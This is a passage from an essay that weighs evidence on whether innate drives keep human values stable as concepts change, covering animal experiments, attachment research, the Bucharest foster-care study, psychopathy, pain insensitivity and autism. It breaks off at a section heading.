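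These groups were small, with seven to eleven mice in most tests, but the results are consistent with one another. They come close to showing a drive in the objection's sense, since activity in an identifiable set of cells is aversive and makes an animal seek company.

The evidence that the circuit is innate is less direct, because these mice had grown up with others and might have learned to need them. But the isolation neurons belong to a particular genetic type, and the need differed between inbred strains. All six strains that Liu and colleagues tested showed a rebound after isolation, weak in two of them and strong in one called FVB. FVB mice go blind, so the researchers checked whether blindness explained their strong reaction. It didn't, since FVB mice with restored vision reacted just as strongly. Genes therefore affect how strong the drive is. (People also differ in the strength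 of their social signals, with psychopathy as the usual extreme example.)

The reunion neurons are in the region where Byrnes would look for the "person flag", but they are not an obvious match. The flag should turn on for any member of the species, whereas these neurons responded much more to reunion with a companion than to a strange female, a pup or a castrated male. Mice have to learn who their companions are, so learned information probably reaches this circuit, as Byrnes's theory requires for people. The experiments didn't trace where that information comes from.

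### Do babies prefer helpers?

Needing company is different from caring about others. A 2007 study by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom is the best-known evidence that something more like morality appears early. *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) describes the procedure. Babies of six and ten months watched a puppet try to climb a steep hill and fail. A "helper" then bumped it up the hill, or a "hinderer" bumped it back down. When the babies could reach for one of the two, most chose the helper. In further tests they chose the helper over a neutral character, and the neutral character over the hinderer.

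*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* pointed out that the climber in the original videos bounced after reaching the top, so babies might have liked whichever character they associated with bouncing. Hamlin replied with experiments that set the bouncing against the social content of the scene. She reported that the babies' preference depended on whether the climber looked towards its goal, which shouldn't matter to babies who only liked bouncing.

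A more serious problem is that other laboratories have had trouble replicating the result. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the study with detailed advice from Hamlin, using animated videos and somewhat older babies. Sixteen of the 32 babies reached for the helper, the number expected by chance. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test, run by ManyBabies, a consortium that carries out the same infant experiment in many places. Thirty-seven laboratories used the same method, and the babies showed no preference for helpers.

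It is unclear what went wrong. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) give three possible explanations in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, a review of the consortium's first decade: babies may not have the preference, the method may fail to bring it out, or something about the COVID-19 pandemic may have affected the results. They add that larger samples can't fix an unreliable measure. Some evidence still supports the preference. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports a positive result from a different scene involving a ball, measuring looking time instead of reaching. Looking time may be less noisy, since each baby reaches only once.

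The several failures in this literature outweigh the one success, so I think it remains unproven that infants reliably prefer helpers in their first year.

The objection doesn't depend on this preference. A baby could have every drive that Byrnes proposes and still not care which puppet helped. Even if six-month-olds reliably showed the preference, they could have learned it since birth. The failures do weaken the stronger idea that children start out with moral judgements and only need to refine them.

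### How a hated lever became attractive

A salt experiment in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) bears on how fixed drives are. Robinson and Berridge used a tube in each rat's mouth to deliver a salt solution about three times as salty as seawater. Just before each dose, a metal lever appeared in the cage along with a sound. A second lever appeared before doses of sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

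After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats, which had never been short of salt, with drugs that mimic the effects of severe sodium loss. The next day, they presented the salt lever again without delivering any salt. The rats went straight to the lever and began sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their response to the other two levers didn't change.

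The timing is important because the rats had not yet tasted the salt in their new state, and so had no pleasant experience of it to learn from. The error-correcting rule in the earlier worked example couldn't produce this result. It would give the lever a negative weight during training and leave it there until a better signal arrived. A simple alternative is to calculate the lever's value afresh each time:

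value of the lever = (how strongly it predicts salt) × (what salt is worth to the body now)

Suppose the lever predicts salt with strength 1, and its value is that strength multiplied by what salt is worth to the rat. If salt is worth −1 to a rat with plenty of sodium and +1 to a depleted one, the lever's value goes from −1 to +1 when the rat becomes depleted, even though the rat has learned nothing new about the lever. The rat learns the strength of the prediction, while an innate rule sets the worth of salt. This formula is a simplification, but *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* develops the same basic idea, that the body's state alters the value of a learned cue. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces the idea back to the psychologist Frederick Toates, who suggested in the 1980s that a cue for food would motivate a hungry animal strongly and a full one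 much less.

Once the rats had recovered their sodium, the lever lost some of its attraction. This test is less clean than the first because the rats had been freely drinking a weaker salt solution in the meantime, but the result supports the same conclusion.

Researchers haven't worked out exactly where in the brain this happens. Robinson and Berridge found that the lever and the depleted state together produced a large rise in activity in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum that receives dopamine. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reported that blocking dopamine receptors there had no effect on the animals' appetite for salt itself, even though dopamine neurons responded to salt differently depending on sodium balance.

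The experiment suggests another way for a value to survive a change of concepts. If a learner's new concepts still let it predict what will happen next, an innate rule can evaluate the prediction immediately, without a series of new encounters. Salt is an easy case, however, because the steering system can detect it by taste, and it has no equivalent sense for a friend's hidden sadness.

### Three meanings of "fixed"

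The salt rule is fixed even though the rats' reaction reversed, so it helps to separate three senses of the word:

- *Same circuit*: the same cells remain connected in the same way.
- *Same rule*: the same inputs, including the state of the body, always produce the same signal.
- *Same output*: the same outside situation always produces the same signal.

| Case | Same circuit? | Same rule? | Same output? |
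|---|---|---|---|
| A rat sees the salt lever before and after losing sodium | Probably | Yes, on the simplest reading | No, repulsion becomes attraction |
| A mouse meets a companion after five minutes or five days alone | Probably | Yes, on the simplest reading | No, the need grows with time |
| A child sees her cousin's fake tears before and after learning about pretence, on Byrnes's model | Yes, in the steering system | Yes | No, the pang disappears |
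| A female mouse meets pups before and after pregnancy | No | No, unless past hormones count as an input | No |

The objection depends on the rule staying the same, or at least not changing just because the child has changed her mind about what people are. The rule's output can change, and if it never did, a child would go on feeling a pang at tears she knew to be fake, which would count against the objection.

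### Puberty, parenthood and social rank

Some rules change during life. Children have little or no sexual interest in anyone before puberty, but a few years later it can be one of their strongest motives. Chen and Macosko describe such changes as an evolved response in which particular triggers alter the relative strength of competing drives. They compare this to updating variables in software, whereas learning in the cortex is more like training a neural network.

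Becoming a parent can change an innate circuit itself. Male mice that have never mated often attack pups, but fathers usually look after them. In females, Rachida Ammari and colleagues showed in *Hormone-mediated neural remodeling orchestrates parenting onset during pregnancy* (2023) that pregnancy hormones act on a group of neurons in the medial preoptic area, close to the cells that track isolation. Oestradiol makes these neurons quieter at rest but easier to excite, and progesterone permanently adds connections to them. Afterwards the neurons respond more strongly and more selectively to pups, and this change outlasts the hormones that caused it.

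A defender of the premise could say that the real rule always included hormones, so that it was "respond to pups this way before pregnancy and that way after it." This works for pregnancy, but any change can be explained by adding its cause to the rule's inputs, and a rule that fits every possible change makes no predictions.

A better defence is that the objection is about signals that stay the same when a child's *concepts* change, and new concepts don't cause puberty or pregnancy. A girl reaches puberty whatever she believes about biology. Such changes show that innate drives are not constant over a lifetime, but the drives remain independent of what the person believes.

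Social rank makes it harder to separate innate drives from learned concepts. Chen and Macosko include dominance among the triggers that change the steering system. An animal's rank depends on its dealings with others, and in humans it also depends on ideas such as popularity, seniority and respect. If a person's understanding of her own standing can alter her drives, then her concepts can affect the steering system's rule as well as the inputs to it. How much this happens in people is an open question. Marblestone judges the steering system to be far less plastic than the cortex, which suggests that concepts are unlikely to rewrite it completely, but it is not perfectly separate from them.

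### Panksepp and Barrett

Emotion researchers disagree about whether evolution can simply supply emotions such as distress at another's pain, as we have assumed so far. Two of the most influential positions have very different consequences for the premise.

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp held that all mammals inherit certain emotional systems in the deeper parts of the brain. In *Affective Neuroscience* (1998) and later work, he named seven: SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PANIC (later PANIC/GRIEF) and PLAY. He capitalized the names to mark them as technical terms. PANIC/GRIEF produces distress at separation and is closely related to attachment, and CARE produces nurturing.

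Panksepp's strongest evidence comes from experiments that intervene in the brain. Electrically stimulating particular sites deep in the brain makes an animal show an organised emotional reaction, such as an attack or an attempt to escape. Animals will also work to turn some kinds of stimulation on and others off, which suggests that the stimulation feels like something to them and isn't merely moving their muscles. Similar sites have similar effects across mammals. Rats that lose their cortex soon after birth still play-fight, which would be hard to explain if play depended on concepts in the cortex. Marblestone adds in Asterisk that researchers have found laughter circuits by tickling rats. In Panksepp's account, learning determines what sets off each system and what a person thinks about the resulting feeling, while the system itself stays much the same.

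If Panksepp is right, premise 1 is well supported. On his account, a child inherits signals for grief and care, and when she reorganises her ideas about people, she changes only what triggers those signals.

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues in *How Emotions Are Made* (2017) that the brain constructs emotions with the help of learned concepts. She starts with how much each emotion varies. An angry person's heart may speed up or slow down, and they may shout, cry or go quiet. Brain-imaging studies have not found a region that is active in every case of fear and only in fear. A rat in danger may freeze, run or attack, and different circuits control these actions, so calling any one of these circuits the fear circuit seems arbitrary.

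In Barrett's theory, the brain constantly predicts what the body will need and uses past experience to make sense of what it feels. An unsettled stomach can be hunger before lunch, anxiety before an exam or longing at an airport, depending partly on which concept the brain applies. Barrett accepts that some feeling is present from birth, but only in a general form that ranges from pleasant to unpleasant and from calm to agitated.

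On this view the premise is only partly true. When the child rebuilds her concept of sadness, she also changes what she can feel when she sees her friend, because the old concept was part of the old feeling. Her bodily needs and general sense of good and bad would remain fixed, but they are too broad to explain why she still cares about this friend in particular. That continued care would have to come from something else, perhaps her learned concepts themselves or the adults who teach her the new ones.

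The two sides can often accept the same experimental result and explain it differently. When someone feels shame after electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus, a follower of Panksepp will say that the electrode reached an inherited emotional system. A follower of Barrett can say that it caused an unpleasant bodily state, which an adult with a concept of shame then experienced as shame. Stimulating a newborn would be a better test, but it can't be done.

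The isolation experiments narrow the gap somewhat. Barrett can reasonably deny that a mouse feels lonely in the human sense, but a general unpleasant feeling isn't enough to explain the results. Neither food deprivation nor physical restraint activated the isolation neurons, although both are presumably unpleasant. The mouse brain has a signal specifically for lack of company, and the objection requires only that this signal exists, whatever one calls it. Nobody has yet found comparable cells for compassion, which the child in the running example needs.

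## Attachment as an innate system whose expectations are learned and revised

The closest human counterpart to the isolated mouse is a small child who can't find her mother. Nobody can record from single cells in a toddler's hypothalamus, but psychologists have observed in great detail how children behave in this situation. Most of them interpret this behavior through attachment theory, which the British psychoanalyst John Bowlby began developing in the 1940s. The theory matters to the objection because it combines an inherited goal with representations that the child learns and revises.

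### Bowlby's control system

*Attachment and Loss* (Bowlby, 1969) describes attachment as a control system, which compares the present state of something with a target and acts to reduce the difference. The body controls its temperature and blood pressure this way. In attachment, the child uses her behavior to control how close she is to a particular person.

The attachment system can switch on when a child is tired, hungry, cold, ill or in pain, when her mother is absent, leaving or pushing her away, or when something alarms her or another child rebuffs her. What switches it off depends on how strongly it is active. A badly frightened two-year-old needs to be in her mother's arms, while a slightly uneasy one may only need to see her across the room.

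Bowlby's idea can be put as a simple inequality, though this is a simplification of his model. The child seeks her caregiver when

closeness she needs now > closeness she believes she has

The left side depends on the child's tiredness, pain and alarm, and the right side is her learned estimate of how available her mother is. Pushing a clinging child away tends to make her cling harder because the rebuff lowers that estimate and widens the gap between the two sides.

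A child may crawl, shuffle, walk or run to her mother, and Bowlby mentions that children with severe limb damage from thalidomide got there by rolling. But she is not born with this flexible system. A newborn's cry does not vary with her mother's distance, and neither does a four-month-old's smile. A child starts only in her second year to call more when she thinks her mother is far away and less when she thinks her mother is coming. The goal of being near her mother seems to develop out of simpler inherited behaviour.

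### Working models

The child uses what Bowlby calls an *internal working model*, a learned representation of her caregiver, her surroundings and herself, to estimate how close her mother is and what her mother will do next. She bases her plans on the expectations this model provides.

A child's model of her mother goes through something like a small-scale ontological change. Before about nine months, she probably can't think about an absent person well enough to search for one. By her second birthday she may understand that other people have goals, but she has a poor idea of what they are. Bowlby describes a boy of nearly two who offered his mother his teddy bear to get back a knife she had taken from him. In a 1961 study by John Flavell, children chose a birthday present for their mothers from objects that included a toy truck and a lipstick. At most half of the three-year-olds chose sensibly,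 and one picked the truck. Nearly all the six-year-olds chose sensibly. Most children learn to take their mother's separate goals into account during their fourth and fifth years.

As the child's model changes, different things can reassure her. Being told that their mother is available means little to two-year-olds but a lot to most four-year-olds. Later, a telephone call, a letter or a photograph may be enough if the need isn't too strong. Bowlby thought that attachment behaviour lasts throughout life, and that its outcome stays much the same while the means of reaching it become more diverse.

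The theory therefore has the structure that the objection requires, in which changing representations serve a lasting goal. It also raises the symbol grounding problem again, because inherited senses that can register a hug can't recognise a letter as a kind of closeness. Byrnes's learned predictors offer one possible solution. If one of these has learned to predict the relief of contact from a voice on the telephone, that prediction alone could produce some of the relief.

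The birthday present is an example of value continuity. The three-year-old who gives her mother a toy truck wants to please her, and at six she still does, but she knows much better how. Bowlby stresses that young children make such mistakes because they understand poorly, not because they lack goodwill. But the attachment system can't explain the goodwill, because its function in his theory is to keep the child safe, and needing one's mother is different from caring what she would like. There is some evidence that attachment and goodwill are connected. In one study Bowlby cites, children who were securely attached at 15 months were more sympathetic to other children's distress at three and a half. This is only a correlation, and kind parents could be the cause of both.

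### Cloth and wire mothers

In the 1950s, most psychologists held that a baby has a few basic drives, such as hunger, thirst and pain, and comes to love her mother because her mother satisfies them. They considered this love a "derived" drive, learned from being fed, and would have denied that closeness was an inherited goal.

Harlow (1958), in *The Nature of Love*, objected that learned rewards of this sort lose their power fairly quickly once the food stops, while people stay attached to their mothers long after their mothers stop feeding them. He tested the derived-drive theory by separating food from comfort. He gave each of eight newborn monkeys two warm dummy mothers, one made from a block of wood covered in sponge rubber and terry cloth and the other from wire mesh. Four of the monkeys got their milk from the cloth mother and four from the wire one.

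Over 165 days, both groups spent far more time on the cloth mother. The monkeys that fed from the wire mother even became less responsive to her as they got older, the opposite of what one would expect if feeding produced the affection. When Harlow frightened the infants with strange objects, they ran to the cloth mother regardless of which one had fed them. (One of these objects, according to *Love in Infant Monkeys* (1959), was a mechanical teddy bear that advanced while beating a drum.)

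Harlow also put four of the monkeys into a small, unfamiliar room for three minutes at a time. When the cloth mother was there, they clung to her at first, but after a few sessions they began to explore, returning to her in between. When she was absent, they often froze in a crouch or ran about screaming, and their scores for emotional distress were about twice as high.

These groups were very small, but the contrast was large, and it is strong evidence against feeding as the source of the bond. Harlow's results also show how much the monkeys had to learn. Four other infants had grown up without any dummy mother. In the strange room, the cloth mother did not calm them, and they were slightly more distressed when it was there. Monkeys may inherit a liking for soft contact, but they apparently have to live with a cloth mother before it makes them feel safe. A padded block of wood is enough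 to satisfy that liking, as one would expect from the crude detectors in Byrnes's model.

Harlow took the dummies away from four monkeys when they were about five and a half months old. For the next six months, the monkeys continued to open a door more often to look at the cloth mother than at the wire mother or an empty box. However, other tests during those months let them climb onto the cloth mother and cling to her, so they still received the original comfort at intervals. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a learned value, in this case the attachment, can survive without its signal.

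### How stable attachment patterns are

Children differ in what they expect from their caregivers. Mary Ainsworth, a psychologist who worked with Bowlby, devised the Strange Situation to study these differences. A one-year-old spends about 20 minutes in an unfamiliar playroom, and her mother leaves and comes back twice. Most children seek contact when their mother returns, accept comfort and go back to playing. Ainsworth called these children securely attached. About 20% avoid their mother when she returns ("avoidant"), and about 10% both seek contact and resist it ("resistant"). A child's pattern correlates strongly with how her mother treats her, so it is reasonable to use it as a rough measure of the child's working model.

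Bowlby's 1982 edition reports several studies that classified infants' attachment patterns at 12 months and again at 18 months. The pattern was the same for 81% of 47 infants in one study and for 96% of 50 in another. If 70% of children are secure, 20% avoidant and 10% resistant at both ages, two unrelated classifications would still agree for 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of them. Both observed figures are well above that, but because so much agreement could occur by chance, 81% is weaker evidence of stability than it first appears.

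These were middle-class families whose circumstances changed little. In a sample of 100 children from disadvantaged families, a third changed pattern in the same six months. Mothers whose children went from secure to anxious reported more stressful events than mothers whose children stayed secure. Another study observed about 60 infants with each parent and found no correlation between an infant's pattern with one parent and with the other. At this age, the pattern seems to reflect the child's relationship with a particular parent more than a general trait of the child.

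The evidence is less consistent over longer periods. *Mapping the Influence of Infant–Parent Relational Quality on Life Course Relationships*, a review of longitudinal studies, found six that compared attachment in infancy with attachment in adulthood, with mixed results. There is more evidence on other outcomes, which early attachment predicts only weakly. *The Predictive Validity of the Strange Situation Procedure* (Nivison, Caldo and colleagues, 2023) cites meta-analyses that found correlations of 0.19 with later social competence among peers, −0.15 with aggressive or disruptive behaviour and −0.07 with symptoms such as anxiety. Even the largest correlation accounts for less than 4% of the variation between children (0.19² = 0.036), and the paper notes signs of publication bias in this literature.

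Some researchers hold a "prototype" view, in which an early model persists underneath later changes. *Analyzing Stability and Change in Dyadic Attachment* offers some support for this view, because young adults' attachment to their parents was fairly stable in the year after they left high school, even though many had left home. But the study began at the end of high school, so it can't establish that what it measured goes back to infancy.

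The weak long-term stability of attachment classifications doesn't count against the objection, because the classifications measure what children have learned to expect. A child who is secure at 12 months and resistant at 18 months still wants her mother but is less sure that her mother will be available. The right side of the inequality has changed, while the rule behind the left side may be the same. High stability wouldn't have proved that the rule is fixed either, because a child in an unchanging family has little reason to revise her expectations. A better test of the innate part is whether attachment still appears when a child has hardly anyone to attach to.

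### The Bucharest Early Intervention Project

At the start of this century, many abandoned children in Romania were growing up in institutions. *Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care* describes institutions there with about 12 children to each caregiver. Fox, Nelson and Zeanah (2017) review what happened when they and their colleagues moved some of these abandoned children into families, in *The Effects of Psychosocial Deprivation on Attachment*.

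The project recruited 136 children, with an average age of 22 months, from six institutions in Bucharest. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* reports that the investigators drew names from a hat to choose which half of the children would go to foster families, whom the investigators had trained and continued to support. The other half received the usual care, which mostly meant staying in the institutions. Foster care was scarce in Romania at the time, so the project had to create its own.

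Before the draw, the investigators observed each child in the Strange Situation with her favourite caregiver, or with one who knew her well if she had no favourite. Coders who didn't know the children's backgrounds rated how fully each child had formed an attachment, from 1 (no sign of attachment) to 5 (complete attachment). Every child in a comparison group from ordinary Bucharest families scored 5, but only 3% of the children in institutions did. The other children in institutions showed absent, incomplete or odd attachment behaviour.

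Fox and colleagues write that Bowlby and Ainsworth had not considered this possibility. Both had assumed that an infant would attach to some adult, even an abusive one.

Smyke, Zeanah and colleagues (2010), in *Placement in Foster Care Enhances Quality of Attachment Among Young Institutionalized Children*, compared the groups again at 42 months and found that 49.2% of the foster children had secure attachments, against 17.5% of those in usual care. Because the children were assigned to the groups at random, it is hard to attribute this difference to the kind of child who gets a foster family. The investigators also let children in the usual-care group leave for families whenever a place came up. Most of that group stayed in institutions until at least the age of five, according to *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression*, so these moves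 had a limited effect on the comparison at 42 months and, if anything, would have made the difference smaller.

Foster children who joined their families before 24 months were also significantly more likely to be secure than those who joined later, and Fox and colleagues conclude that timing is critical. This part of the evidence is weaker because the draw decided which children went to foster families, but not how old they were at the time. By 42 months, the children who moved early had also spent longer with their new families, over two years in some cases compared with about one year in others, so the effects of an early start and a long stay are difficult to separate.

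Bowlby describes an older British study that followed 51 children who had spent their first two years in institutions. By age eight, 20 of the 25 adopted children seemed to have close, affectionate relationships with their new parents, so two years without a family had not made attachment impossible. But many of the children who were close to their mothers were also friendly to strangers without much discrimination.

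The same problem appeared in Bucharest. When the children were 54 months old, an unfamiliar adult came to the door and asked them to go off with her. Children who had lived in institutions went more often than children from ordinary families, and the foster group fell in between. Foster care greatly reduced emotional withdrawal but only modestly reduced this indiscriminate friendliness. *Attachment disorder symptoms in foster children* cites other studies in which the friendliness persisted after children joined families, and a more recent one in which it tended to fade. One possible explanation is that the drive for company survives early neglect, but children only partly make up the learning that normally directs it towards particular people.

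The effects may extend to concern for others. Among the boys in the project, secure attachment at 42 months predicted fewer callous-unemotional traits, such as a lack of guilt or empathy, at age 12.

### An innate system that needs the right input

These results are less surprising given what Bowlby meant by "innate". Petters (2019), in *The Attachment Control System and Computational Modeling*, explains that Bowlby thought infants inherit simple responses, such as crying, clinging and smiling, and that a caregiver's reactions help combine these into a working system. He did not think of attachment as a blueprint that matures without experience. *The Politics of Attachment* adds that these responses may never combine properly if no familiar caregiver is available. *Early Secure Attachment as a Protective Factor Against Later Cognitive Decline* cites Panksepp for the view that attachment probably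 comes from several social and motivational systems working together, so the brain may not have a single attachment circuit.

Under ordinary conditions, inheritance more or less ensures that a child will attach to someone. Experience determines whom she attaches to, what she expects from them, and, in extreme conditions, whether she forms a full attachment.

This makes attachment a weaker guarantee of stable values than a constant signal would be. The rats in the salt experiment could draw on their innate rule whenever they needed it, and a signal like that could rebuild a lost value at any age. Attachment seems to depend on the right input arriving early, and the same input may have less effect if it comes late. Bowlby also believed that a child's working model becomes steadily harder to change as she grows. If so, an older child's attachments are stable partly because of what she has already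 learned, and the second premise of the objection overstates the role of innate signals.

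## What happens to values when the innate signals differ

The children in Bucharest inherited ordinary drives but missed the care those drives depend on. People with unusual innate signals who grow up in ordinary homes offer a way to test the objection's second premise, that innate signals are what keep human values continuous.

Neuropsychologists would look for a *double dissociation*. If one patient can read but not write, writing might just be harder than reading, so that any brain damage affects it first. A second patient who can write but not read rules out that explanation and shows that the two abilities depend at least partly on separate mechanisms.

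This section aims to distinguish between the signal a child gets from another person's distress and her understanding of other people's minds. If the premise is right, her values should depend on the signal. A child who understands her friend's sadness but feels no pang should care less about it than most children would, while a child who feels the pang but is slow to work out what other people think should care roughly as much as anyone else.

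### Callous-unemotional traits

Psychologists say that a child has *callous-unemotional traits* if she shows little empathy or guilt and her emotions seem shallow. The same traits form the core of psychopathy in adults. According to *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?*, the extreme form affects 1–2% of the general population and as many as half of violent offenders. Many people with psychopathy understand others well enough to deceive them, so they look like good candidates for the first half of the test.

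There is good evidence that callous-unemotional traits run in families for genetic reasons. In *Evidence for substantial genetic risk for psychopathy in 7-year-olds*, Viding, Blair and colleagues (2005) collected teachers' ratings of 3,687 twin pairs. They picked out 459 same-sex pairs in which at least one twin scored 1.3 or more standard deviations above the mean for these traits (roughly the top tenth).

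Their method takes twins with high scores and measures how far the other twin in each pair falls back towards the average. In an invented example, the high-scoring twins are 2 points above the mean. If their identical twins average 1.6 points above it, they keep 80% of the gap. If the fraternal twins of high scorers average 0.8 points above it, they keep 40%. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people, so doubling the difference between the two percentages estimates how much of the gap comes from genes: 2 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.8. This equals the share that identical twins keep, so genes explain all of their resemblance and the estimated effect of their shared home is zero.

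Viding and colleagues found a strong genetic influence on high scores for callous-unemotional traits. For antisocial behaviour in children who also had these traits, Viding (2010) gives a heritability of 0.81, and the 2005 study found no effect of shared environment. In antisocial children without the traits, genes and shared environment each had a moderate influence.

A heritability of 0.81 doesn't show where in the brain the genes act. A gene that weakened a signal in the hypothalamus and a gene that made the cortex worse at learning from other people's tears would both contribute to it. *Role of Callous and Unemotional (CU) Traits on the Development of Youth* (2021), a systematic review, reports that researchers have not identified any specific genes for psychopathy, and that a child's inherited temperament affects how other people treat her. Twin studies generally count the effects of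 that treatment as genetic. Upbringing also seems to matter in some samples. *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* (Tuvblad, Fanti and colleagues, 2016) reported an influence of shared environment, and in Bucharest the boys with secure attachments later had fewer callous-unemotional traits.

A more basic problem with the ratings is that a teacher who rates whether a child cares about other people's feelings is partly rating the value itself. To show that a weak signal causes weak concern, researchers need a separate measure of the signal.

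In 1997, the psychologist James Blair and his colleagues showed pictures to 18 men with psychopathy and 18 other offenders while measuring skin conductance, which rises when arousal makes a person sweat. The men with psychopathy reacted less than the others to pictures of people in distress, but about as strongly to threatening pictures. We would expect this if their innate signal for distress in particular were weak, but many years of not caring about the people they hurt could also have caused it.

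Weak emotion is also less closely tied to weak concern for others than the premise suggests. *Genetic and environmental aetiology of the dimensions of Callous-Unemotional traits* (Henry, Pingault and colleagues, 2015) analysed parents' ratings of 5,092 pairs of 16-year-old twins. The best-fitting model had a general factor plus separate factors for callous-uncaring and unemotional traits. Some teenagers are apparently more callous than their lack of emotion would predict, and others less.

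It is also unclear whether people with psychopathy have ordinary moral concepts. Most children distinguish *moral* rules from *conventional* ones at an early age. For example, they say hitting is wrong even if the teacher allows it, but talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it. In 1995, Blair reported that ten men with psychopathy did not make this distinction, while ten other offenders did. Oddly, the men with psychopathy treated the conventional rules as moral ones, perhaps because they wanted to make a good impression.

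In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl asked 109 male offenders to identify the moral violations in a list of acts. They told the men in advance how many there were, so that nobody could gain by condemning everything. The men's overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they identified the violations.

People with psychopathy can apparently know the rules and still give them little weight, as the premise predicts. But they are not a clean case of altered signals with normal concepts because, as Viding notes, children with psychopathic tendencies are also poor at recognising distress. A child who doesn't notice that her friend is sad won't feel a pang about it, even if the circuit that produces pangs is healthy.

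### People who have never felt pain

Pain is one of the simplest innate signals, and a very small number of people are born without it. They have normal intelligence and, in at least some forms of the condition, can feel touch and heat. If caring about someone else's pain requires feeling pain oneself, these people should be fairly indifferent to other people's pain.

*Is pain the price of empathy?* (Danziger, Prkachin and Willer, 2006) compared 12 patients who had never felt pain with people who could. Both groups gave similar ratings to other people's pain in imaginary situations, from a mosquito bite to having a tooth drilled without a painkiller. The patients were also about as good at seeing pain in faces. *Misery and Empathy* (Neurocritic, 2006), a blog post on the study, adds that the groups had similar scores on a questionnaire about emotional empathy.

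The patients did differ when they watched video clips of accidents, such as a gymnast falling from a horizontal bar or a boxer spraining an ankle. The clips did not show the injured person's face or include any cries. The patients rated the pain lower on average, their ratings varied more, and they found the clips less unpleasant to watch. Patients with higher empathy scores rated the pain higher, a relation not found in the comparison group.

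This counts against a simple version of the premise, in which each value needs its own matching signal. The patients had never felt pain but could still feel for other people, and they made mistakes mainly when nothing in the scene showed that the person was suffering.

Byrnes's model can account for both results. He thinks the predictor of a child's own displeasure also responds to other people's displeasure. This predictor can learn from hunger, fear and grief as well as from pain. It therefore responds to a contorted face, which suggests displeasure of some kind, but not to a fall onto the back, which has never been followed by displeasure in the patient's own life. But this is an explanation after the fact, and other theories might explain the results equally well.

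Danziger later proposed something similar. In 2009 he and two other colleagues scanned the brains of 13 patients and 13 other people while they watched injuries and pained faces. Jarrett (2009) reports in *The empathic powers of those who can’t feel pain* that two regions associated with pain, the insula and the mid-cingulate cortex, became active in both groups. Danziger's team suggested that these regions respond to how upsetting a scene is, and that the patients may have drawn on emotional pain they had felt themselves. Patients with higher empathy scores also showed more activity in regions used to imagine another person's point of view. Danziger says in Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine* that empathy is "far from automatic" for these patients.

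Activity in the brain's usual "pain" regions doesn't show that a person is feeling pain, whether their own or somebody else's. Health Imaging describes another experiment in which researchers applied painful stimuli to the hands of two people who can't feel pain and four who can, and these regions responded normally in all six. Danziger's team also couldn't measure the amygdala, where Byrnes expects to find some of the learned predictors, because nearby bone interfered with the signal.

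The premise is more plausible for the value of keeping one's own body safe, which pain serves directly. Scientific American's *MIND on Pain* quotes the geneticist Geoffrey Woods, who studied families in northern Pakistan with children who could not feel pain. The children had many cuts, bruises and scalds. One boy used to entertain people by sticking knives into his arms and jumping out of trees, and he died after jumping off a roof. These children presumably knew that knives cut and that falls break bones, but without pain this knowledge did little to restrain them.

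A missing signal does more damage to a value that has no other support. Concern for others can draw on several kinds of distress, so losing one leaves it mostly intact. These patients are therefore a poor test of what would happen to someone who lacked every kind.

### Autistic children and moral rules

Testing the second half of the double dissociation requires people whose innate signals are intact but whose concepts of other minds develop unusually. Autistic children seemed to fit this description. Around the age of four, most children realise that someone can believe something false. If a boy puts his chocolate in a cupboard and his mother moves it while he is out, they understand that he will look for it in the cupboard. Autistic children often start to pass such tests later.

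In 1996, Blair asked autistic children the same sort of questions about moral and conventional rules that he had asked offenders. Even those who failed tests of false belief distinguished the two kinds of rule. Three years later he measured the skin conductance of 20 autistic children while they looked at pictures. The autistic children and the children in two comparison groups all reacted more to pictures of people in distress than to neutral pictures, but only the comparison groups reacted more to threatening pictures.

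The men with psychopathy reacted to threats but only weakly to distress, and the children did the opposite, which is close to a double dissociation. The comparison is rough, though, because it is between adult offenders and schoolchildren. The children's unusual reaction to threats also means one can't assume all their innate signals were typical.

In 2006, Alan Leslie, Ron Mallon and Jennifer DiCorcia tested whether autistic children condemn any act that makes someone cry. Some of their stories featured a "cry baby" who gets upset for no good reason, for instance because another child won't give up her own cookie. Neither autistic children nor typical preschoolers blamed the child who ate her own cookie, but both groups condemned ordinary cases of harm. The victim's distress wasn't enough to make the children call an act wrong. They also seem to have used some idea of what each child was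 entitled to, which a signal that responds to tears can't supply by itself.

Some researchers doubt that these results show normal moral judgement. Margoni and Surian (2016), in *Mental State Understanding and Moral Judgment in Children with Autistic Spectrum Disorder*, argue that autistic children may rely heavily on consequences. Hitting usually hurts someone and talking in class usually doesn't, so a child could tell the two apart without considering anyone's intentions.

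A better test uses stories in which intention and outcome conflict, such as a child who breaks something while trying to help. Results so far are mixed, according to *Narrative discourse comprehension in Greek-speaking children with autism spectrum disorder* (2026). In one study it describes, autistic children did worse than others on an advanced false-belief test but could still identify the character with bad intentions. Those who failed the test completely tended to judge rule-breaking more rigidly. In *Moral Foundations Theory Among Autistic and Neurotypical Children* (2022), Dempsey, Moore and colleagues consider autistic people's moral judgements broadly similar to other people's and object to treating every difference as a deficit.

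On the whole, the evidence supports a limited version of the prediction. Children can care about harm before they understand false beliefs, but their concepts affect how they apply that concern. A girl who doesn't yet take intentions into account may care about her injured friend as much as anyone and still blame the wrong child for the accident. These children also acquired a concept late, which is different from replacing one concept with another.

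### Two adults with brain damage in infancy

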